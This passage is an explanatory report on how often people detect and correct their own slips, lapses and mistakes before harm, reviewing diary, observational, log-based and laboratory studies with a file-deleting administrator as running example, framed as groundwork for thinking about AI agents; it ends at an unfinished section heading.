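# How often people catch and correct their own errors before harm, and what that implies for AI agents

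## What does it mean to catch one's own error before harm?

People make errors in every kind of work and correct many of them before anyone else notices. For a long time, psychologists and safety engineers concentrated on why errors happen and how to prevent them. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) describes a later shift towards studying whether people notice their errors and still have time to prevent harm. The psychologist James Reason argued for this shift in his 1990 book chapter *The detection of errors*. He reasoned that since nobody can guarantee that errors will be eliminated, people need better ways to limit the consequences. The same question applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Some of those actions, such as deleting a database, are hard or impossible to undo.

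### Slips, lapses and mistakes

A system administrator deleting an old project's files to free disk space could go wrong in at least three ways. She could mean to delete the 2018 directory but type 2019. She could type the right directory but forget to make her usual backup first because a colleague has just interrupted her. Or she could carry out her plan exactly but wrongly believe that nobody uses the files, when the payroll program reads them at the end of every month.

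The wrong directory is a slip, an action that differs from what the person intended. The forgotten backup is a lapse, a failure of memory that usually makes the person skip an intended step. The deletion of the payroll files is a mistake, an action that went as intended but followed a wrong plan. Blavier and colleagues, who take this classification from Reason, tie each type to a stage of action. Mistakes arise in planning, lapses while the person holds the plan in memory, and slips in execution. In their example of making coffee, someone who absent-mindedly pours milk into the machine has made a slip, someone who forgets to make the coffee has had a lapse, and someone who thinks the water has to boil before it goes into the machine has made a mistake.

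The type of error affects how easily a person can notice it. After a slip, the administrator still knows the right directory and can compare it with what she typed. A lapse leaves no action to check. After a mistake, comparing what she typed with what she intended shows no problem because the two match, so she needs some other sign that the command was wrong.

A second classification is based on how much thought the task demands. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) traces it to Rasmussen and Jensen's studies of industrial plant operators in the 1970s. Skill-based performance is practised routine that needs little conscious attention. Rule-based performance means applying a known rule of the form "if the situation is A, do B". Knowledge-based performance means reasoning through a situation for which the person has no rule. Reason placed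 slips and lapses at the skill-based level and divided mistakes between the rule-based and knowledge-based levels.

The administrator's mistake could be rule-based or knowledge-based. It was rule-based if she followed a house rule that files untouched for three weeks are safe to delete, and applied it to files that a monthly program reads. It was knowledge-based if she was new to the system and tried to work out which programs depended on the directory. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason gives parallel cases from medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. One who uses the wrong formula to adjust a kidney patient's antibiotic has made a rule-based mistake, and a junior doctor who does not know that kidney patients need an adjustment has made a knowledge-based one.

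The line between skill-based and rule-based performance depends largely on a person's training and attention, according to *EEG-Based Cognitive Control Behaviour Assessment*, a study of air traffic controllers. The same task can therefore fall at different levels for a novice and a veteran.

All of these are errors because the person did not intend what went wrong. By contrast, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a violation as "a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure" and adds that most violations are well-meant attempts to get the job done. An administrator who knows she should make a backup but skips it because she is late has committed a violation. She already knows she skipped it, so she has nothing to detect. Alexander left intentional violations out of her study of how pilots detect errors for this reason.

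On the server, though, her violation looks exactly like the lapse, because both appear as a deletion with no backup before it. *Reducing number entry errors* makes the same point about a wrong figure in an expenses spreadsheet. The user may have hit the wrong key, copied correctly from the wrong receipt, or inflated the claim on purpose. The types differ in the person's intention, which a record of actions does not contain. Even someone who can ask about the intention will not always get a clear answer, and HSE warns that some errors are difficult to place in a single category.

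### Detection, identification and recovery

Catching an error usually takes several steps, and a person may complete one without managing the next. Detection is realising that an error has occurred, with or without knowing its nature or cause. Identification is working out which error it was. Recovery is dealing with the consequences. Kontogiannis (1999), in *User strategies in recovering from errors in man–machine systems*, divides the process slightly differently, into detection, explanation and correction.

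In the earlier example of a slip, the administrator expected to free 20 gigabytes, but the server reports 200. She knows that she has done something wrong but not what, so she has detected the error without identifying it. She scrolls back through her commands and finds 2019 where 2018 should be. She has now identified the error, but she cannot recover the files unless a copy exists.

People can also recover from an error without finding its cause, and Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, a paper on designing software around its users, point out that this is sometimes the best course. The administrator could restore the whole disk from last night's copy without learning which command did the damage. This would bring the files back, but if the wrong directory name is in a script that runs every evening, they will be gone again tomorrow.

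Rizzo and colleagues also put a stage before detection, which they call mismatch. The person notices something that clashes with what she knows or expects, but has not yet connected it with anything she did. Suppose an administrator makes an error that stops a web page from loading, a user complains, and the administrator blames the network. She has noticed a symptom of her error but has not detected the error itself. Anyone measuring how often people notice their errors has to decide whether to count mismatch or detection. Here, detection means that the person has connected the problem with her own action.

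Blavier and colleagues explain that people recover from an error either by undoing its consequences or, especially when these are irreversible, by containing them. An administrator who cannot restore lost payroll files may still stop the payroll program before it runs on incomplete data. If the staff are then paid correctly and on time, she has prevented wrong payments, although the files are still lost. Whether she caught the error before harm therefore depends on whether the harm is defined as the loss of the files or the wrong payments, and researchers have to choose a definition before they count anything.

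### The catch rate

The detection delay is the time between making an error and noticing it. The time to harm is the time between the error and the last moment when starting a correction would still prevent the damage. That moment can come well before the damage itself. If payroll runs at midnight and restoring the files takes two hours, the administrator has to start by ten o'clock.

The detection rate is the share of errors that the person who made them notices at all. The catch rate is the share that the same person notices and corrects before harm, and it is the product of three chances:

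catch rate = P(she notices) × P(she notices before the time to harm runs out, given that she notices) × P(the correction works, given that she notices in time)

Here is the formula with invented numbers. Out of 100 slips like working in the wrong directory, the administrator notices 80, so the first factor is 0.80. In 60 of those 80 cases, the detection delay is shorter than the time to harm, so the second factor is 0.75. The restoration succeeds in 54 of those 60, so the third factor is 0.90. The catch rate is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90, or 54 per cent, well below the detection rate of 80 per cent.

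The words "given that" matter because each factor depends on the one before it. If a new alert makes her notice ten more slips, all after the deadline, the detection rate rises to 90 per cent, but the second factor drops from 60 in 80 to 60 in 90, and the catch rate is still 54 per cent. For the same reason, it is risky to multiply a detection rate from one study by figures for delay and repair from two others. The errors that people notice quickly may also be the ones that are easy to repair, and figures from separate groups of errors would not show that link.

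Not all of the other 46 slips will end in harm. A colleague will catch some of them, which prevents the harm but does not count towards the administrator's own catch rate. Others will have no consequences. Reason writes that the vast majority of errors are inconsequential and that many pass unnoticed by everyone. The share of errors the administrator does not catch is therefore an upper limit on how often errors of that kind end in harm, and the true figure may be far lower.

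Reason also stresses that circumstances, much more than the psychology of the error, determine how bad the outcome is. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, while working the wrong control in a nuclear plant can contribute to a catastrophe. In the formula, circumstances mainly affect the time to harm and the chance of repair. If the server keeps deleted files for thirty days, the administrator may have most of a month to notice her slip. If it erases them immediately and holds no other copy, she has only the second or two between typing the wrong name and pressing Enter to catch the same slip.

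### How researchers count errors

Each factor in the formula is a fraction. The first is the hardest to measure because its denominator includes errors the person never noticed. Outside the laboratory, researchers have four main ways to count errors, and each misses different ones.

One way to count errors is to send an observer. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a systematic review, describes how an observer follows the nurse, notes every dose and then compares the notes with the prescriptions. The method's great strength is that the observer can count errors the nurse never notices. Alexander recounts a 1962 hospital study by Barker in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, none of whom noticed any of them. The investigators extrapolated to about 51,000 errors a year, while the hospital had 36 reports on file.

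But Barker's error categories all describe doses already given, missed or late. A nurse who picked up the wrong bottle and put it back would not have added to the 93, so the study is not evidence that nurses catch none of their errors. Comparing doses with the prescription also misses prescribing errors, because a nurse who gives a wrongly prescribed drug as ordered counts as correct.

Computer logs have nearly the opposite gap. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) search hospital records for a sequence that suggests a corrected error, in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within minutes and promptly enters a changed version. In one year, clinicians at their health system placed about 21.4 million orders and cancelled 385,965 of them within half an hour. Roughly a third of the cancelled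 orders fitted the sequence. The rest were a mixture of errors and ordinary changes of mind that could not be distinguished using the log alone.

Even a perfect match may not be an error, since new laboratory results can also prompt a quick change. The researchers therefore telephone the clinicians within six hours and ask what happened. They confirmed errors in 130 of the 151 cases flagged for wrong frequency. The larger limitation, which Spector and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method finds only errors caught before they reach the patient. Because it does not count the errors that were missed, it cannot give a detection rate. A cancelled order also does not prove that the clinician noticed the error unaided. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed fifteen such studies and found very little on how clinicians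 came to notice their own errors. In one study, pharmacists had cancelled nearly half of the erroneous medication orders.

Diaries capture everyday errors that no observer or computer records. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, 189 volunteers wrote down their slips for a week and averaged 6.4 each. Sellen, in *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), used a diary study to collect nearly 600 slips, lapses and mistakes and sorted them by how people had noticed them. Diaries are very good for studying how people notice errors, but they cannot give a detection rate, because people record only the errors they know about and remember to write down. Laughland and Kvavilashvili, in *How long should a diary be kept?*, had volunteers record their memory errors for 28 days and got surprisingly few. The volunteers may have had good memories, or they may have forgotten things without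 realising it or forgotten to fill in the diary.

Incident reports miss errors that nobody noticed and almost all errors that people corrected within seconds. Alexander studied voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an American scheme that shields pilots from penalties for unintentional violations if they report within ten days. She found relatively few slips and many lapses and mistakes. She suggests that pilots correct most slips before there is anything to report, so the scarcity of slips in the reports is not evidence that pilots rarely make them. The protection from penalties also skews who reports, since airline pilots have a livelihood to protect and therefore more reason to report than weekend fliers. Of the 1,091 reports that met her selection criteria, she could use only 245, largely because so many did not state how the error was detected.

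Serious harm is not always reported either. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events* (2025), inspectors from the US health department searched hospitals' incident reports and other surveillance systems for cases of patient harm they had already identified, and found that half were missing.

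## How do people notice that they have made an error?

To notice an error, people have to compare what they meant to do, or expected to happen, with what they perceive. Norman developed this account in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) from about 1,000 slips, about 200 of them from his own collection. Because people sometimes stop themselves halfway through a slip, he concluded that they must monitor their actions separately from selecting and performing them. Monitoring reveals an error only if the action differs from the intention and the person can compare the two.

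An intention is hard to compare with the actions that carry it out. The intention to drive home is abstract, while the actions are hand movements on a steering wheel, so nobody can judge a turn of the wheel by comparing it directly with the wish to get home. Norman proposes that people break an intention down into smaller and smaller steps and make a separate comparison at each level. When someone speaks, for instance, one comparison covers pronunciation and another covers word choice.

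People can miss an error at one level when they are checking at another. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the side mirror but said "window" instead. The passenger was confused and asked what to do, but the driver repeated the request several times without noticing the wrong word. Norman suggests that the driver missed the error because "window" came out properly and the driver was checking only for that.

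The administrator who deletes the 2019 directory instead of the 2018 one could miss her slip in the same way. She may feel her finger land on the wrong key, but if she is thinking of the wrong year, her fingers will hit the keys she has in mind, and she will notice the slip only if she compares the year with the project she meant to delete.

### Noticing from the action itself

In *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Sellen distinguishes three ways people notice their own errors: from the action itself, from its outcome, or from a constraint that blocks the next step. The diaries in her study also contained errors that somebody else pointed out.

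Typing is the clearest example of people noticing an error from the action itself, because a typist can often tell that she has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. Rieger and Bart (2016), in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, explain that a typist can compare the intended result of a movement with either the result she observes or the result her brain predicts from the command it has just sent to the muscles. The second comparison needs no feedback, so she may sense an error while the keystroke is still under way, though possibly too late to stop it. Skilled typists hit wrong keys with less force than right ones, which suggests that they are already trying to hold back. Typists also learn a lot from touch and the feeling of movement. In an experiment by Rabbitt that Rieger and Bart cite, typists who could see neither the keyboard nor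 their copy still detected and corrected about 60 to 70 per cent of their errors.

When typists can see the screen, however, they rely heavily on it to judge whether they have made an error. The psychologists Logan and Crump secretly corrected some of the typists' errors and inserted others that the typists had not made. According to Rieger and Bart, the typists' reports then depended on what the screen showed.

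People can even correct an error without being aware of it. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) had volunteers type single words from dictation, with 1.8 seconds for each, and then say whether they had made an error. In the second of their two studies, volunteers used the backspace key in 3,817 responses but denied making an error in 394 of them. When asked whether they had tried to correct anything, they said no for 241 of those 394. The researchers considered whether the volunteers had forgotten their corrections. People usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, so forgetting would have made denials most common for corrections in the middle of a word, but they were not.

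The catch rate formula starts with the chance that the person notices the error, so it would leave out these unconscious corrections. This probably matters little for dangerous commands, because nobody restores a deleted directory without knowing it, the way they might replace a letter with a quick, practised movement.

People have more trouble noticing an error from the action itself when the wrong action is a familiar routine. Blavier and colleagues give the example of someone who sets out to make coffee and makes tea instead. Every movement is correct for making tea, so nothing feels wrong. Following Sellen, they explain that the person's attention has wandered from what she intended, and she can notice the slip only when her attention returns to it. An onlooker usually cannot help, because making tea is a sensible thing to do.

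### Noticing from the outcome

A person who does not notice an error from the action itself may notice it from an unexpected result. According to Alexander's summary of Sellen, she must have some expectation about the outcome, the outcome must be observable, she must pay enough attention to see it, and she must connect what she sees with what she expected.

The administrator who expected to free 20 gigabytes and saw 200 met all these conditions, but she could easily have failed to meet one. She might have had no idea how large the old project was. The server might have reported nothing, or she might have closed the window before reading the report. She might also have read it and assumed that a colleague had been clearing out files that morning. In each case, she would have deleted the same files without noticing her slip.

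Outcomes can also take a long time to reveal an error. One person in Norman's collection poured orange juice into a coffee mug and drank it. She noticed the slip only when she wanted coffee and saw leftover juice in the mug.

People can also look for errors they know they tend to make. Blavier and colleagues mention the habit of writing last year's date in January. Someone who knows she does this can check the date on a letter even if nothing looks odd. An administrator who has deleted the wrong year's files before might list the remaining directories after every deletion. These checks don't depend on a surprising result, but they find only errors the person has learned to look for.

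### Being blocked or told

People sometimes notice an error because it prevents them from continuing. In Blavier and colleagues' example, someone tries to open a door with the wrong key and the lock does not turn. Sellen calls such a constraint a limiting function. It can stop a person who is paying no attention, but only if the wrong action happens to be impossible. If the administrator types 2081, she gets an error because there is no such directory, but if she types 2019, the server deletes the directory with that name.

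Another person can also point out the error, although the person who made it may not believe them. In one of the slips Norman collected, someone telling a story about a water skier who was almost hit by another boat said "car" instead of "boat". When a listener pointed this out, the storyteller was sceptical until a second listener confirmed it.

### What Sellen's diaries can and cannot measure

Sellen's diaries came from 75 people, and Alexander reports how the errors in them divided up:

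| How the person noticed | Share of recorded errors |
|---|---|
| From the outcome | 39.5% |
| Through a reminder or by remembering (lapses) | 26.2% |
| Through another person | 15.6% |
| From the action itself | 11.2% |
| Through a constraint | 7.6% |

Sellen set the lapses aside because she thought people notice them through a fundamentally different process. Of the remaining slips and mistakes, people noticed just over half from the outcome and about 15 per cent from the action.

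The true share of errors that people notice from the action is probably higher than 11.2 per cent, because diaries are likely to miss many of them. Few people would stop to write down every wrong key they immediately corrected, and Norman suspects that people catch some slips so early that they are not conscious of them. This probably explains much of the difference between the diary figure and the large number of errors that typists catch by touch.

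Other people pointed out 15.6 per cent of the errors in the diaries, and the diarists noticed the other 84.4 per cent themselves. The diaries can't show what share of all their errors people notice, because they leave out every error that nobody noticed. Suppose the diaries contained 600 errors, of which the diarists noticed 506 themselves. If another 600 errors went unnoticed, the diarists would have noticed 506 out of 1,200, or 42 per cent. If 5,400 went unnoticed, they would have noticed 506 out of 6,000, or about 8 per cent.

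The errors people record in a diary are not a random sample of the ones they notice, either. In *Memory Problems at Work*, Eldridge, Sellen and Bekerian (1992) collected 182 memory problems from staff at two research institutions. They warn that people may be more likely to report problems with severe consequences. Norman gave no percentages for his own collection because he thought they would be misleading.

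### Why mistakes are harder to notice than slips

A mistake lies in the intention itself, so an administrator who deletes files without realizing that payroll needs them will find no mismatch between her command and what she meant to do. The immediate outcome may also look right, because the directory disappears and the free space grows by the amount she expected. Her expectations come from the same false belief as her plan, so a result that fits them is no evidence that the plan was right. The first sign of trouble may come when the payroll program fails at the end of the month, and even then she has to connect the failure with a deletion she made weeks earlier.

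Something outside her own reasoning usually has to reveal the mistake. The server might block the deletion of a file that the payroll program has open, or a colleague who knows about payroll might see what she is doing. Blavier and colleagues report that in complex and stressful work, often only another person can discover a wrong diagnosis, because the operators can become fixed on their own explanation. They also cite experiments by Doireau and others in which observers noticed mistakes more easily than slips in other people's work. People checking their own work usually notice slips more easily, and the comparison account offers a likely reason for the difference. An observer cannot see what the person intended, so a plausible slip is hard to recognise, but the observer can judge the plan against his or her own knowledge.

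People do notice some of their own mistakes without such help. Blavier and colleagues point out that people often act some time after forming an intention, and in the meantime they may think of it again and see that it conflicts with something else they know. If the administrator plans on Monday to delete the files on Friday, she has four days to remember payroll, but she has almost no time to reconsider if she deletes them within a minute of planning to.

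Experiments support the idea that mistakes are harder to notice than slips, though not uniformly. Alexander describes a clear gap between the two in Allwood's study of statistics problems and a less consistent gap in a database study by Rizzo and others.

### Why lapses depend on memory

If a person forgets both a step and the intention to take it, Norman writes, "there is little to signal the error to either the person or an onlooker". An administrator who forgets to back up files before deleting them sees the same screen as if she had backed them up. The missing backup has no visible effect until she needs it.

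She can notice the lapse only if something reminds her or the intention comes back to her. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason gives the example of returning home to find a letter still on the hall table. One office worker in the study by Eldridge and colleagues left the building while someone held the door open, and discovered the next morning that the switch next to their name was still set to "IN".

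Blavier and colleagues explain how people detect lapses through research on prospective memory, the memory for things a person intends to do. They use Ellis's model, in which an intention has three parts: that the person will do something, what she will do, and when. Someone who has to return a library book on Monday must remember all three that day. If she first remembers on Tuesday, the memory that would have prevented the lapse a day earlier still allows her to compare her intention with what she did and realise that she forgot.

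People may remember a forgotten intention because of something around them or with no apparent cue. Seeing a bank, for example, may remind someone to make a payment or to call a brother who works in banking. Blavier and colleagues describe a week-long study, published by Sellen and others in 1996, in which participants used an electronic badge to signal whenever they remembered a task they had been given. Their surroundings reminded them more often than they remembered spontaneously. They were also less likely to think of the task shortly before or after an opportunity they missed than around one they took. This suggests that an intention weak enough to be forgotten is also less likely to come back soon afterwards, which makes it harder to notice the lapse quickly.

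Intentions tend to persist until the person feels that she has fulfilled them. Blavier and colleagues trace this idea to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who thought that an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person satisfies it. Her feeling that she has finished can be wrong. An administrator who starts a backup, takes a phone call and returns wrongly believing that the backup is complete may never think of it again. If she instead believed, wrongly, that she had not made the backup, she would only make a second copy.

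If the administrator is unsure whether she made the backup, she can check. Blavier and colleagues note that people tend to check by looking for a result, such as sugar in the coffee, instead of searching their memory for the action. This works only when the action leaves a trace. Reason observes that someone in the shower may not remember whether she has used shampoo, because any evidence has washed away. A backup leaves a file, so the administrator can find out in seconds, but only if she doubts that she made it.

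Blavier and colleagues call their model preliminary. They caution that most research on prospective memory deals with one-off intentions, and they are unsure whether the findings also apply to habits. The findings may therefore not apply to the administrator, who routinely makes a backup before a deletion and may never form a separate intention to do it.

Researchers can partly solve the counting problem by asking people to list their intentions in advance. In *Why do we forget?*, Haas, Hering and colleagues (2026) had 102 distance-learning students enter two non-routine plans for the next day each evening, over two five-day periods. The students did not carry out 565 of the 1,823 plans, but they said they had forgotten only 54. More often, they had rescheduled the plan or run out of time. Counting every missing action as a lapse would therefore have overestimated forgetting roughly tenfold.

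The students listed their plans beforehand, so Haas and colleagues could estimate the share they forgot, which was about 3 per cent. The researchers could not tell how often the students would have noticed a forgotten plan on their own, because the smartphone app showed them each plan again the following evening before asking whether they had carried it out.

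## What share of their errors do people catch in laboratory and office tasks?

Diaries and computer logs cannot give a detection rate because they leave out the errors nobody noticed. In a laboratory, researchers set the task and know the right answer, so they can count those errors too. In the experiments below, people noticed between 45 and 86 per cent of their errors, and in a study of computer users at work they noticed 96.5 per cent. These are detection rates, so the catch rates are probably lower.

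### Statistics problems

In 1984 the psychologist Allwood published an experiment in which 16 people solved two statistics problems while thinking aloud. According to Alexander, they noticed 69 per cent of their errors overall. They noticed 87 per cent of execution errors, such as adding up a column of figures wrongly, but only 52 per cent of solution method errors, such as choosing the wrong formula. Alexander equates execution errors with slips and solution method errors with rule-based mistakes.

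Execution errors made up 62 per cent of the total and solution method errors 21 per cent. Most of the others were skipped steps (9 per cent) or errors in higher-level mathematics (5 per cent), which Alexander equates with knowledge-based mistakes. The figures imply that participants noticed only roughly a quarter of these other errors. Out of every 100 errors, they noticed 69, including about 54 execution errors (87 per cent of 62) and 11 method errors (52 per cent of 21), which leaves only 4 from the other 16 or so. The estimate is loose because the percentages are rounded, and it assumes that the breakdown covers unnoticed errors as well as noticed ones. But it fits Alexander's remark that people find it difficult to detect their own omissions.

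Allwood distinguished three kinds of episode in which people detected errors. In a direct error hypothesis episode, the person suddenly realises or suspects that she has made an error, straight away or some time later. In an error suspicion episode, she finds a result strange or unexpected but has not yet identified it as an error. In a standard check, she reviews her work without having noticed anything odd.

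Suppose a student is calculating the average height of her class. She may suddenly realise that she typed 136 centimetres instead of 163, which is a direct error hypothesis. She may get an average of 16 metres and wonder why, which is error suspicion. Or she may add up the heights again because she always does, which is a standard check.

In Allwood's experiment, students detected 64 per cent of their execution errors through sudden realisation, but only 23 per cent of their method errors. Suspicion led them to detect 22 per cent of execution errors and 26 per cent of method errors, so the whole gap between the overall detection rates for the two kinds of error comes from sudden realisation. That fits the comparison account, since a student who uses the wrong formula is doing what she meant to do.

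Participants found 2 per cent of execution errors and 5 per cent of method errors through standard checks. These shares are small partly because participants had already noticed many of the errors. About 15 of every 100 execution errors and 53 of every 100 method errors were left to find, and in both cases participants found only around a tenth of those by checking. But they chose when to check, so these figures do not show how many errors they would have found if they had checked every step.

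An earlier experiment gives some idea of how much instructed checking helps. *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) also had participants think aloud while solving two statistics problems, but instructed them to check the previous step in various ways. Participants noticed 25 of their 56 errors (45 per cent) while solving the problems, and the checking instructions led them to eliminate nine of the remaining 31 (29 per cent). The instructed checks did better than the voluntary ones in Allwood's later experiment, but still left most of those 31 errors uncorrected.

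The 45 per cent is also far below the 69 per cent that Allwood found two years later with a similar task. Some of the difference may be chance, because there were only 56 errors from a small group of people. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the detection rate for statistics problems in general.

Participants in the 1982 experiment most often noticed an error because a calculation gave an extreme value, though they had not necessarily expected a particular value. Rizzo and colleagues argue that people can judge a result against knowledge they recall on seeing it. A student calculating the average height of her class may never have guessed the answer, but if she gets 16 metres, she immediately remembers how tall people are. If she uses the wrong formula and gets 1.71 metres instead of 1.66, she has no reason to question the answer.

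Rizzo and colleagues add that knowledge a person uses in one situation may not come to mind in another. The student might therefore miss the wrong formula in her own work even though she could explain the mistake if asked. A test of her knowledge would not measure how often she notices such errors while working on a problem.

### Searching a database

Rizzo, Bagnara and Visciola (1987) applied Allwood's three kinds of episode to computer work. They asked 16 people to think aloud while solving problems with a database. The participants noticed 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86 per cent. Errors by the same person tend to be similar, so 1,277 errors from 16 people are weaker evidence than 1,277 from several hundred people would be.

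The experiment had two conditions, each with four sessions. In the varied-complexity condition, the researchers changed how complex the task was from session to session, while participants kept using the same database operations and were likely to find them increasingly automatic. In the same-record condition, participants looked for a different item each time, but always in the same record. Alexander reports how they noticed each type of error:

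| Type of error and condition | Sudden realisation | Suspicion | Standard check | Not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses, varied complexity | 72% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Slips and lapses, same record | 82% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Rule-based mistakes, varied complexity | 42% | 35% | 9% | 14% |
| Rule-based mistakes, same record | 82% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Knowledge-based mistakes, varied complexity | 15% | 57% | 10% | 18% |
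| Knowledge-based mistakes, same record | 29% | 37% | 2% | 32% |

Some rows don't add up to 100. The largest discrepancy is for slips and lapses in the same-record condition, where the figures total 96, so participants may have missed as many as 9 per cent of those errors.

In the varied-complexity condition, participants missed between 14 and 18 per cent of each of the three types of error, so those results alone give little reason to think that mistakes are harder to notice than slips. In the same-record condition, participants missed 5 or 6 per cent of slips, lapses and rule-based mistakes but 32 per cent of knowledge-based mistakes.

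Practice may explain part of this. Rizzo, Bagnara and Visciola found that participants noticed more of their errors as they got better at using feedback and specifying what they intended to do. Returning to the same record in every session may have helped them notice familiar kinds of error but not question a wrong idea about how the database worked. Slips were the most common errors in both conditions, so the 32 per cent probably comes from fairly few knowledge-based mistakes and may be imprecise.

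The types of error differ more clearly in how participants noticed them. Participants noticed most slips and lapses through sudden realisation, but in both conditions they noticed knowledge-based mistakes most often through suspicion. So they usually had to see something odd on the computer before they questioned a plan they had reasoned out.

Alexander treats sudden realisation as noticing an error from the action itself. Detecting errors this way was much rarer in the diaries behind *Detection of Everyday Errors*, probably because diarists left out many errors that they corrected at once. But the two categories don't match perfectly, because a sudden realisation can also come well after the action.

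Participants missed 16 per cent of slips and lapses in the varied-complexity condition, even though slips should be the easiest errors to notice. Rizzo, Bagnara and Visciola attribute this to the distance between the level at which people specify an intention and the level at which they carry it out. Someone working out how to find a record has little attention left for the keys she is pressing, so she is more likely to make a slip and less likely to notice it. For the same reason, an administrator diagnosing a failed server could easily type the wrong directory name, even if she almost never does so on a quiet day.

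Standard checks were more productive than in Allwood's experiment, at least in the varied-complexity condition, where they caught about a third of the errors of each type that participants had not noticed in another way. But in the same-record condition, they caught only 2 of every 34 remaining knowledge-based mistakes. People who check a plan using the same wrong belief that produced it are likely to approve it again.

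Participants noticed slips at similar rates in the statistics and database experiments. They noticed 87 per cent of execution errors in the statistics problems and between 84 and 95 per cent of slips and lapses in the database. The rates for rule-based mistakes differed much more, at 52 per cent in the statistics problems and 86 and 94 per cent in the two database conditions. A different mix of error types cannot explain this gap, because these rates are all for the same type of error.

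Feedback from the task is a more likely explanation. A search based on the wrong rule may return nothing or a record the person clearly didn't want, while a wrong formula still gives a number. If this is right, the rate for rule-based mistakes in one task is a poor guide to the rate in another unless both tasks give people similar evidence of an error.

### Computer users at work

*Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design* (Zapf and colleagues, 1994) compared computer users at work with volunteers in two word-processing experiments. The people at work noticed 96.5 per cent of their errors, a higher rate than in either experiment. At that rate, someone who made 20 errors a day would miss three or four in a five-day week.

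The researchers also found that people had more trouble detecting errors in complex tasks. This may help explain the high detection rate at work, if office staff mostly handle familiar documents and procedures while volunteers in experiments face unfamiliar ones. A secretary who writes the same kind of letter every day knows what it should look like and will quickly notice a missing paragraph, while a volunteer seeing the letter for the first time has less to compare it with.

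Part of the difference could also come from how researchers count errors. In an experiment, they know what the finished document should contain, but at work they may not know that a figure in a letter is wrong or that the letter should have gone to another customer. If the user doesn't notice the error either, it isn't counted. Suppose users noticed 96.5 of 100 recorded errors, but they and the researchers both missed another 10. The true detection rate would then be 96.5 out of 110, or 88 per cent. If they both missed 30 instead of 10, it would be 74 per cent.

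Zapf and colleagues also found that half of all errors were detectable only by the user, and that the computer system helped with no more than 22 per cent. A spelling checker can flag "teh", but not a discount typed as 25 per cent when the writer meant 15. Errors in complex planning were the hardest for a computer to help with. The errors that people find difficult to notice are therefore often difficult for software too, so adding an automatic check will not necessarily catch the errors that people miss.

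Alexander doubts that laboratory results like these apply to work such as flying. In most experiments, participants worked at their own pace on fairly simple tasks, with few other demands on their attention. In these respects a typical office is more like the laboratory than like a cockpit, so neither the experiments nor the 96.5 per cent can replace measurements of people working under pressure.

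### Reason's averages

In his 1990 book *Human Error*, Reason gives average detection rates of about 86 per cent for skill-based errors, 73 per cent for rule-based errors and 70 per cent for knowledge-based errors. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), a page on an aviation safety website, lists the same averages, with ranges of 75 to 95 per cent for skill-based, 50 to 90 per cent for rule-based and 50 to 80 per cent for knowledge-based errors.

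SKYbrary does not name the studies behind these figures. Allwood's results fall inside the ranges, and so do most of the results from the database experiment. But participants in the same-record condition noticed 94 per cent of their rule-based mistakes, and those in the varied-complexity condition noticed 82 per cent of their knowledge-based mistakes. Both rates exceed SKYbrary's ranges for those types of mistake, so the ranges cannot be the lowest and highest results from these two experiments.

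The ranges are more informative than the averages. The average for rule-based errors is only three points higher than the average for knowledge-based errors, while the ranges are 40 and 30 points wide, so the averages give no reason to expect people to notice rule-based errors more often in any particular task. People don't necessarily notice even skill-based errors more often than knowledge-based ones, since the lowest rate for skill-based errors is below the highest rate for knowledge-based errors.

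SKYbrary attributes the lower average for rule-based errors to less helpful feedback. After a skill-based error, people usually see that the action did not work, but after a rule-based error, the action at first seems to have worked.

An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, repeats averages like these but adds a time limit. It says psychologists report that people can detect 70 to 86 per cent of errors immediately after making them. The two numbers match Reason's averages for knowledge-based and skill-based errors, which SKYbrary lists without a time limit. Allwood's participants sometimes noticed an error only later in the task, and he still counted it as detected.

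The word "immediately" matters because the article uses the figure to recommend a delay before an action takes effect. Its example is an email program that holds outgoing messages for several minutes so that the sender can recall or edit them. A five-minute delay helps only with errors the sender notices within five minutes. Reason's averages support the idea that people notice many of their errors, but they do not show how many people notice soon enough for a short delay to help.

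### Correcting the errors they notice

SKYbrary also reports that people both detect and correct about 70 per cent of skill-based errors, 50 per cent of rule-based errors and 25 per cent of knowledge-based errors. It gives no source for these shares either. Reason's book is one of several on the page's reading list, but SKYbrary does not connect the shares to any of them. These shares deserve much less confidence than a rate from a described experiment, because readers cannot tell who made the errors, what the task was or what counted as a correction.

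If the shares are roughly right, people are almost as likely to notice a knowledge-based error as a rule-based one but about half as likely to correct it after noticing. Dividing each share by the matching detection rate gives the chance that a person corrects an error once she has noticed it, which is about 81 per cent for skill-based errors (70 out of 86), 68 per cent for rule-based errors (50 out of 73) and 36 per cent for knowledge-based errors (25 out of 70).

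That pattern is plausible. Someone who notices a slip normally knows what she meant to do and can do it now. Someone who notices that her reasoning has led to an absurd result may not know which step was wrong or what the right plan would be. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, she has detected the error but not identified it. The student who gets an average height of 16 metres because of a misplaced decimal point can fix it in seconds, but if she has misunderstood the statistical method, she may have to learn it before she can correct anything.

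Whether the first student does better than the second also depends on whether the error can be undone. Both students can start the calculation again. An administrator who deletes files by typing the wrong directory name knows what she should have typed, but knowing it doesn't restore the files. The advantage of slips over mistakes could therefore be much smaller for dangerous commands than SKYbrary's shares suggest.

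### An average over all types of error

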